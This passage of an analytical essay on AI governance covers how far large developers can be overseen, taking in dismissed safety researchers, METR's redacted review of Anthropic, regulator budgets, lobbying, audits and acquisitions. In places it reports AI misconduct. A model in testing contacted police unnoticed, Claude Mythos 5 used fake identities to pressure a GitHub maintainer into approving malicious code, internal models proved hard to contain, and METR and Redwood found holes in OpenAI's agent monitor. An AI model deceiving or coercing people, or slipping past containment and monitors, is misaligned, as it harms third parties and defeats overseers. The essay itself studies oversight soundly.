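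The later check might never have happened. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. If a developer had kept no transcripts, or had not disclosed the tip, nobody could have traced the spam message and the developer would have had no incident on its record. The episode is evidence that a large developer can miss its own models' conduct for months, but not that a small one would have caught it sooner.

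Anthropic shut down the testing process once it found the tip. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour, so a lack of authority was not the problem in this case. At OpenAI, some staff had known about the message board and let the test continue.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

Warnings move between teams only if employees are willing to pass them on. In early October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

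NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three fired employees denied mishandling sensitive information and alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings.

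Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their permissions allowed. A developer has good reasons to protect some information, since details of a security flaw could help an attacker. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI was entirely justified. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes an open letter in which the researchers wrote that the company's statements had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share are safest saying less, including to other teams.

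The researchers addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They may have written to all three to attract attention. But they had worked on safety inside the company, so their choice also suggests that none of the three was the obvious place to take a complaint.

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned at about the same time after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarises his October 3 essay in The Atlantic, which argued that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He thinks new rules won't be enough because the problem is the culture, which he called "broken" in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety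 lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI says it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson wants frontier developers to copy the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, where several safeguards can each keep a human error from becoming a disaster. If three checks each miss one dangerous fault in ten, and they fail independently, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. OpenAI's technical report likewise recommends overlapping, independent controls for computer security.

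Dividing safety work by subject doesn't provide redundancy, because three specialists who each examine a different danger give every danger only one check. Three reviewers who all rely on the same test results aren't independent either, because a faulty test would mislead all of them. Redundancy requires paying several people to examine the same thing separately, which a large developer can afford more easily. But this slows every launch, and each reviewer may be less careful, expecting another to catch what they miss.

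### Safety staff inside product teams or in a separate unit

Chen argues that merging safety with research lets safety staff influence decisions about models, products and releases earlier and more directly. A separate unit may first see a model when it is almost finished. By then the company has spent the money and announced a date, so the unit can do little except approve the model or oppose its release. Someone who works with the training team could suggest a change months earlier, when it is easier to make. Superalignment's trouble getting computing power also shows that a separate unit can have its own name and leaders and still depend on others for resources.

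The main objection to putting safety staff in product teams is that they usually report to managers who want the product to ship. They may also come to share their colleagues' view of acceptable risk. A broader complaint, which could apply under either design, is that safety staff are consulted but don't decide, because safety costs money and products earn it.

OpenAI's recent history doesn't settle the matter. The first warnings before the Hugging Face break-in came in May and June, before the July reorganisation, so the new structure can't be to blame for missing them. By every account, the Preparedness team still existed then, but having that team didn't prevent the failure. In September, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, which shows that it can stop a release under the new structure. But the company had already trained the model and planned its launch, so the decision isn't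 much evidence that safety staff now act earlier.

Google DeepMind uses both designs. 苗 describes a Gemini Safety team that works on the training of current models and a separate team in the same department, led by Rohin Shah, that studies more severe harms from future AI. This may be the most sensible arrangement for a company that can afford it, although it brings back the risk that neither team will deal with a particular danger.

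Better evidence would come from the companies' own records. For each serious problem, a developer could publish when an employee or monitor first noticed it, when someone with the power to stop the work found out, and when the work stopped. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI put the gap between first noticing the problem and stopping the work at about eight weeks. If embedded staff act earlier, that gap should shrink after a reorganisation, and more objections should arise during training than in the last days before a launch. The number of problems found would be a poor measure by itself, since it could rise just because staff had become better at finding them.

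Developers should also record how often managers overrule safety objections, and whether the person who objected reported to the manager who overruled them. An embedded team that objects early but is always overruled would be no better than a separate unit whose objections sometimes succeed.

A company could also test the designs directly. It could plant a harmless but alarming result in the records of several projects, some with their own safety staff and others that rely on a central unit. It could then measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can halt the work. Because projects differ in other ways, the company would need to repeat the exercise many times and randomly assign projects to each design where possible. Large developers have enough projects to make this comparison, but a start-up with a single team does not.

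## Whether outsiders can see into a large developer and make it change

Records like these would help the public only if a developer published them or let outsiders collect them. Large developers may be the easiest to inspect because they are few and well known, but they may also be the hardest because they know far more than any inspector and have the means to resist.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that frontier developers write safety cases, and argues that the small number of these developers would make the cases easier to review. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In some industries, including nuclear power, a regulator must approve one before it grants a licence. Each case needs its own expert review. A regulator could review frontier developers' cases quickly and thoroughly,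 because training a frontier model takes so much money, computing power and expertise that only a handful of companies do it. Reviewing cases from thousands of developers would be unworkable. Companies that can pay for a frontier model can probably also pay to write a safety case for it.

The opposing argument has four premises:

- Large developers hold the information that an inspector needs.
- They employ most of the experts who could interpret it.
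- They influence the rules and the people who write them.
- So many customers, suppliers and investors depend on them that governments hesitate to stop them.

Buhl and her co-authors accept much of the first two. They expect expertise to stay concentrated in the companies, and they think some of what staff know will be hard to pass on even if the law requires it. They see this as a reason to make developers prove that their systems are safe, since developers are best placed to do so. But someone outside the company still has to judge the proof, and they warn that a regulator who reviews safety cases may come to rely on the industry to know what good practice is.

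### What METR learned at Anthropic

The best test so far of what outsiders can learn took place at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, when METR, the nonprofit evaluator that also investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and used most of that to analyse the data.

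Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts for a future model. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR called this access unprecedented. However, Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

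Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

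METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the increase, and the pace would have reached 1.2 without it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, and said it aimed to protect details "that could accelerate other AI developers". The material METR saw but couldn't describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research down. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged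 that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

His reason is plausible. Details of how to speed up research would help rivals, and the race models give reason to fear that. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders can't tell how much of it serves safety and how much serves the business. The redactions also depend on the subject. Earlier in 2026, METR had assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from the exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Developers may be more willing to let an evaluator describe what their agents might do wrong than to reveal how they build the next model.

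Anthropic also dropped one planned check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That split would have shown whether a developer puts the resources it gains from growth into safety, and no large developer has published a reliable figure for it.

### What Anthropic had told the public

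METR compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this to investors. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

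According to Brinsa, METR suggested that readers would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two". The public sentence was literally true, since the figure was 1.97. But two was also the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, and a reader of the August report could not have known how close the company was to it. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company defines dramatic acceleration as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects that pace and AI is a plausible cause.

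In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had judged that the previous risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse.

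These disagreements are the best answer to critics who think METR is too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be a real check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It takes no cash from developers, but the free use of their models is worth a lot of money. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end their access whenever it likes. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such connections would have to step aside.

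METR then published two assessments that embarrassed Anthropic in places, so the ties evidently didn't stop it from criticising the company. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Gyges's point about power is harder to answer, because an evaluator that can publish unwelcome findings still can't require a company to show it more documents. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

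Whether the exercise shows that a large developer is harder to oversee than a small one depends on how they are compared. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so METR had about one full-time person for every 2,100 employees. At a start-up with 40 staff, the same ratio over the same eleven weeks would give an evaluator about one working day, which probably would not be enough to establish the start-up's pace of research. Anthropic also keeps central records that summarise the work of thousands of people, so anyone allowed to see them can answer some questions easily. Finding one model's misconduct among hundreds of millions of transcripts is a different kind of task, and the company's own first search failed.

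### Models the public never meets

METR's estimate also depended on models that Anthropic had not released. Adding the latest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been one sudden jump, not a lasting change in pace. METR dated each internal model by when it became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Outsiders normally don't have that date, because the public record begins with a release.

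Some models may never be released. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources say these models have been difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests, as reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026). Staff are debating whether to keep future models inside the company, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training stronger ones.

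The sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two companies with thousands of staff each. Still, the report fits what OpenAI has said publicly about GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. This is surely right, because a model with access to a developer's code and computers can do damage even if no customers use it.

Keeping a model internal would also remove most opportunities for outsiders to examine it. There would be no customers to complain, no independent benchmark scores and perhaps no system card. Consumer protection law would barely apply, because nobody would have bought anything. The company's most capable model could end up being examined less than any of its others, even though the decision to keep it internal looks cautious to the public.

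This problem grows with size. A start-up usually has to sell its best model to survive. A developer earning billions of dollars from older models can afford to keep its newest one for its own researchers, and it has enough computing power to run thousands of copies. It might value the advantage over rivals more than the sales.

Embedded evaluators are one way to examine such models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions.

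An outside evaluator with access to a developer's internal systems can find weaknesses but may be unable to confirm that they were fixed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

### The public bodies that examine models

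Governments have more authority than METR but not much more money. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26. Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The European Commission has said that its AI Office has more than 125 staff, but only some of them examine models, and the rest include lawyers and policy officials.

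Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $184 million a day. The British institute's yearly budget equals about half a day of that revenue, and the American sum equals about an hour and twenty minutes. The budget figures are a year or two older than the revenue figure, but even budgets ten times larger would be far smaller than Anthropic's yearly revenue at that rate.

However, a regulator doesn't need as many staff as the company it inspects. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it at all nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take about 250, or a year's work for five or six people. An office of 125 could manage that if the companies cooperated and it could hire the right people. This estimate supports Buhl and her co-authors' central point, because the same exercise at 500 developers would need nearly 300 people for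 a year. Small developers would each take less time, but the regulator would first have to find them.

Public testers can also provoke behaviour that any developer would want to know about, as the British institute did despite its small budget. Bot Mutiny relays Anthropic's account of one of the institute's tests, in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real volunteer who maintains software on the code-sharing site GitHub into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence that this caused real-world harm, but the test evidently wasn't isolated well enough.

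Skilled people are probably scarcer than money. METR also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so adding up the staff of all these bodies overstates the number of independent evaluators. The British and American bodies have relied mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. They share some of METR's difficulty in getting access, which more money wouldn't solve.

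### Influence over the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on US federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta reported about $26 million. The gap reflects Meta's range of businesses as much as its interest in AI, because its lobbyists also work on subjects such as children's safety and competition law. But lobbyists who already know the legislators can take up AI as well, which gives a developer inside a large company an advantage that the size of its research staff doesn't show.

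The cost of lobbying also barely depends on how many customers a developer has. Spending $3 million a year would take 1.5% of revenue from the hypothetical small developer with $200 million, but less than 0.005% from Anthropic at its current rate. Small developers can share the expense through a trade association, but then they have to agree on what to ask for.

The sums for the 2026 elections are much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The money goes to both sides of the debate over oversight, but either way, the companies and people a regulator would supervise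 are helping to choose the legislators who will design the regulator.

The type of regulation affects how large developers can use their influence. Buhl and her co-authors think lobbyists may find it easier to shape a set of specific rules than a review of individual safety cases. But case-by-case review relies on an official's judgement, and an official can do a company a favour without anybody noticing. With few developers, officials would deal with the same company staff repeatedly, which would help them learn the subject but could also make favours more likely.

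There is less evidence that large developers have become too important to stop. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, made changes that included better privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about a month later. A single national regulator could do this when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Today an interruption would affect hospitals, banks and software companies as well as individuals. A long halt would also hurt the companies that build Anthropic's data centres and make its chips, because they are counting on its purchase commitments. All of them would have a reason to oppose a halt.

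President Trump's ban on Anthropic's technology in federal agencies shows that a government can be willing to give up a large supplier. But that dispute was about military and surveillance uses, and the agencies had other suppliers. Stopping all the leading developers at once, or one that a whole industry had built its systems on, would be far more disruptive.

### Who can outvote Anthropic's founders

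In an ordinary public company, shareholders can vote to replace managers whose decisions they dislike. But according to Anthropic's registration statement, its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so they would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. Other investors can sell their shares, ask questions and sue over misleading statements, but they can't order the company to change course.

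The body that can make Anthropic change is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to elect a majority of the board. The trust gives the directors some protection from investors who want faster releases. If the founders wanted to go too fast, it would be the most important check on them, though it hasn't yet been tested publicly in that role. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trust's consent. If that provision still applies, and the founders' new votes count towards the supermajority, the founders could block such a change but couldn't make one alone.

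Founder control is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta, which scores well below Anthropic on safety. Founder control doesn't result from size either, since founders control most start-ups. Companies often give outsiders more say as they grow and raise money, but Anthropic has raised $141 billion and arranged not to give them more say.

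### Subpoenas, lawsuits and share sales

Governments can demand information that METR has to request. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The agency is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it didn't need a new law about AI.

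That power works best against companies that promise a lot. If a developer publishes a long safety framework and a system card for every model, an investigator can compare its conduct with hundreds of statements. The agency has few claims to test for deception when a developer publishes nothing, although it can still pursue that developer for unfair practices. This may give cautious lawyers a reason to advise publishing less.

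*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it wasn't. California sued on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, which it calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and OpenAI points to protections it has built for younger users.

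A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages and make its managers answer questions under oath. In the Hugging Face case, this could settle who knew what in May and June, since OpenAI is still the only source on that. But the suits may take years, and a settlement could keep the documents private. Lawsuits also tend to follow harm, which makes them a weak defence against an unprecedented disaster.

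Large developers attract more legal scrutiny than small ones. A state attorney general who sues a company with a billion users can protect more people, and get more publicity, than one who sues a company with ten thousand. The large company can also pay if it loses. Prosecutors would struggle to justify the same effort against a start-up that might go bankrupt before the trial.

Investors can also sue a developer that sells shares if its filings mislead them. The dates below show how Anthropic's public account of its own acceleration changed in 2026.

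| Date in 2026 | Public statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report puts the research speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two |
| Early November | Anthropic warns investors that it may "imminently" meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| November 5 | METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled, and thinks the mid-July models may already have crossed the early warning threshold |
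| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

Anthropic made the last statement five days after METR's assessment, in the middle of a share sale. It may have been about to make the statement anyway, but its account became more definite within about a week, while it was under outside pressure from both. The statement still came nearly four months after the mid-July models. If Anthropic was already progressing at twice its former pace, it made about eight months of progress at the old rate in that time.

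Share sales reveal less about developers that belong to larger groups. Anthropic has to explain its AI business in detail because it has no other. Alphabet doesn't report revenue from its models separately, and a problem serious enough to worry Anthropic's investors might be too small for Alphabet to mention, given the profits from Google's search engine. A company's range of businesses therefore limits disclosure more than its size does, since a very large company that only makes AI has to tell its shareholders more about AI than a conglomerate does.

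Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for giving METR access, but also endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company for the unredacted assessment and related evidence. If legislators kept the material secret, they could read it without revealing it to rivals. This would address Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, but the public still couldn't check the result for itself.

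### The auditors promised under the White House accord

Regular audits would be more useful than occasional subpoenas. In September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31, 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

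Under these deadlines, a company will choose its auditor before anyone has settled the standards for its controls, so it could pick a firm that suits its current practices. Anthropic has set its own requirements, sensibly asking for evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models and own no shares in the company they examine. It already works with METR, the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and is talking to Hugging Face. Using several evaluators would make it harder for one friendly firm to clear the company.

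Such an auditor would be stronger than METR was in October if it could decide which records it sees, publish its conclusions without the company's approval, and stay in place after an unfavourable report. METR could not decide which records it saw, but it was largely free to publish, since it kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that redactions existed. No voluntary agreement can fully protect an auditor from being removed after an unfavourable report.

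An auditor also needs someone to act on the results. METR said publicly in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't support its conclusion, but Anthropic didn't have to withdraw any model as a result. Under the kind of licensing Buhl and her co-authors describe, a reviewer would treat an AI system as unsafe until the developer had made a convincing case that it was safe, so a failed argument could delay a release.

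The six companies the White House named are all large. That makes sense if the aim is to cover the most capable American models with the fewest auditors, but it leaves smaller developers outside the arrangement, even if one of them builds a model nearly as dangerous.

### Small and open-weight developers

A small developer can be very hard to oversee because nobody is looking. It may have no system cards, no embedded evaluators and no journalists covering it. Three of the smaller companies came last in the 2025 transparency index, although two others came near the top. If such a company deceived its few customers, investigators might hear of it only by accident. Once they arrived, though, they could interview the whole staff in a week, and one court order could threaten the entire business.

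Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it for as long as they like without asking the developer, and no company can redact the results. A student with enough computing power can examine such a model in ways that few outsiders can examine Claude. Even METR, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, did not try its unreleased models. But the weights don't show which data the developer used, what its staff knew before the release, or whether it has a stronger unreleased model.

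Correcting a model is harder than inspecting it. If a company serves its model from its own computers, a regulator who finds a dangerous flaw needs to persuade or compel only that company, which can change the model for every user overnight. An open-weight developer can publish a safer version and delete the old one from its site, but it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, so it couldn't fully comply with a court order to correct the flaw even if it wanted to.

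Whether a developer lets others download its models does not depend on its size. Meta, which has one of the largest budgets in the industry, has released open-weight models, while many small companies never let anyone download theirs. A large developer that keeps its models on its own computers may hide a great deal about them, but it can still switch them off.

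## Acquisitions and partnerships: who answers for the model

To stop a dangerous model, a regulator first has to know which company can switch it off. Acquisitions and partnerships can leave that unclear, because different companies may train the model, sell it and own its developer. An acquisition can also make a developer part of a much larger company without adding any safety researchers.

Four kinds of deal are common. In a full purchase, one company buys all of another. An investor may buy a minority stake in a developer, which agrees to rent computing power from the investor. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff but does not buy the start-up. A developer can also supply its model for use in another company's product.

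| Deal | Who decides on a release | Who holds the safety records | Who usually pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase | The buyer, often through managers it appoints | The purchased company, whose new owner can demand them | The purchased company, if it remains a separate subsidiary |
| Minority stake with a cloud contract | The developer, within the contract's limits | The developer, which shows the investor what the contract requires | The developer; the investor risks only its stake |
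| Licensing-and-hiring deal | Each company, for its own version | The start-up, though the people who understand them may have left | Each company, for its own products |
| Supply of a model inside a product | The developer for the model, the other company for the product | Both, in separate parts | The company that sells the product, and sometimes the developer |

Contracts can change any of these answers, and most of the contracts are secret.

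### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX announced on February 2, 2026 that it had bought xAI (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. xAI's debts, contracts and legal liabilities therefore stayed with xAI, which helped to insulate SpaceX from the European investigation of Grok's sexualised images. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the deal, and TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) cautioned in March that all public information about the deal's structure was indirect or speculative.

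A subsidiary is legally a separate company, even if another company owns all its shares. If it can't pay what it owes, its creditors can take its assets, but the parent normally loses only the value of its shares. This can weaken the parent's reasons to be careful. Suppose a subsidiary has $10 billion in assets, and its model has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the parent can lose only $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A safeguard that removed the danger for $300 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, but the parent would lose money by paying for it. If victims could also claim the parent's own assets, and those were large enough, the safeguard would be worth its cost to the parent too.

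The threat of lawsuits should deter a rich developer more than a poor one only if victims can collect its money. xAI had assumed $12 billion of debt from the social network X and borrowed at least $5 billion more, and its lenders would compete with victims for its assets.

Investors seem to have expected SpaceX to help anyway. Reuters reports that some of xAI's bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before news of the deal to 113.5 cents after it. A parent company may rescue a subsidiary to protect its own reputation or ability to borrow. But someone harmed by Grok has less leverage over SpaceX than a lender SpaceX may need again.

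American courts can make a parent company pay claims against its subsidiary by disregarding the legal separation between them, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They can do this if the parent treated the subsidiary's money as its own or left it with too little to cover foreseeable claims, and if respecting the separation would lead to fraud or serious injustice. Owning and controlling the subsidiary isn't enough. A parent can also be liable for its own actions. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a parent was directly liable if it had run the polluting plant, but that ordinary supervision of a subsidiary didn't make it liable. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, SpaceX's direct liability for Grok could depend on whether its own managers had decided how to test or release the model.

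Musk may since have ended the legal separation that shielded SpaceX from xAI's liabilities. In May 2026 he wrote that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company", according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). If SpaceX merged xAI into itself, it would normally take on xAI's debts and lawsuits. But a social media post doesn't dissolve a company, and xAI could survive as a legal entity even if SpaceX dropped the brand. SpaceX has accepted some responsibility directly, as one of the six companies due to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of December.

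### What happened to safety at xAI

Several people who had worked on safety left around the time of the purchase. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that a co-founder who led research and safety left within days. The head of one of the safety teams, which had produced the company's first risk management framework and first model cards (short documents describing a model), announced their departure at about the same time. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes an employee who had left earlier in the year and told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". According to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), Musk answered that safety is the job of everyone at the company.

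Making everyone responsible can work for a habit such as reporting faults. It works less well for testing whether Grok could help someone build a weapon, because the test needs a specialist to run it and someone with the authority to act on the result.

The neglect began before SpaceX bought xAI, whose safety team was already tiny. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders. No court has ruled on the claim, which concerns events before the purchase.

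SpaceX has changed a lot at xAI since. Musk said in March that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Fortune, 2026). In June, an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet service took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026). But the Future of Life Institute still found no meaningful safety team that month, so SpaceX had either not made safety a priority or not shown outsiders that it had.

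SpaceXAI also remained reluctant to answer questions. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the New York City Council subpoenaed the company in September to testify at a hearing on AI safety, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to appear under oath.

SpaceX has bought a second AI company, Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reports that in April SpaceX had secured the right to either buy the company or pay $10 billion to work with it. A partner with such an option may have influence long before it owns anything. The purchase closed on August 14 and made Anysphere another wholly owned subsidiary, as Nordqvist (2026) reported in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*.

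### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

An investor can have a great deal of influence without owning a developer. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent about 15 months examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out three levels of control in British merger law:

- Material influence is the ability to affect a company's commercial policy.
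- De facto control is the ability to determine that policy.
- A controlling interest is outright voting control.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the degree of influence was high, but that it did not amount to de facto control. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, yet it had no right to appoint a director. It had been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, which let it put pressure on OpenAI and affected what OpenAI could sell. In January 2025, while the CMA was still investigating, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI obtain new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to provide it. OpenAI had also found other investors and made a deal with Apple. The CMA gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for computing in reaching its decision.

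The CMA opened its investigation after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, most of whom had threatened to leave. Within four days, Altman was back at OpenAI and most of the board that had dismissed him was leaving. The CMA found that he might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, though OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part.

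This episode may matter more for safety than the number of board seats. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear authority to remove the chief executive, but it couldn't keep him out once a much larger company had offered the staff jobs. A board that wanted to stop a dangerous release could face the same problem.

The CMA's test concerns a company's behaviour in the marketplace and wasn't designed to settle who is responsible for safety. The authority also stressed that its decision didn't rule out competition concerns. OpenAI told the CMA that OpenAI alone decides which models to develop and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. If so, OpenAI is responsible for safety, even when an investor's contract limits where it can sell the results.

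The timing of the investigation also shows how an authority can lose the chance to review a partnership before it becomes important. The CMA took no action on the 2019 investment because OpenAI wasn't yet selling anything in Britain. By the time ChatGPT had made the partnership important, the deadline for reviewing that investment had passed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reform merger law.

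Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since loosened further. Under terms Microsoft announced in April 2026, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company, although they must normally launch first on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Microsoft and OpenAI also dropped a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), whose history Willison (2026) traces. Under an earlier version, an independent panel would have had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended then or in 2030, whichever came first. The clause gave each company a financial interest in how powerful OpenAI's AI appeared to be. Dropping it removed that conflict of interest, but also the independent panel that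 would have judged the AI's abilities.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

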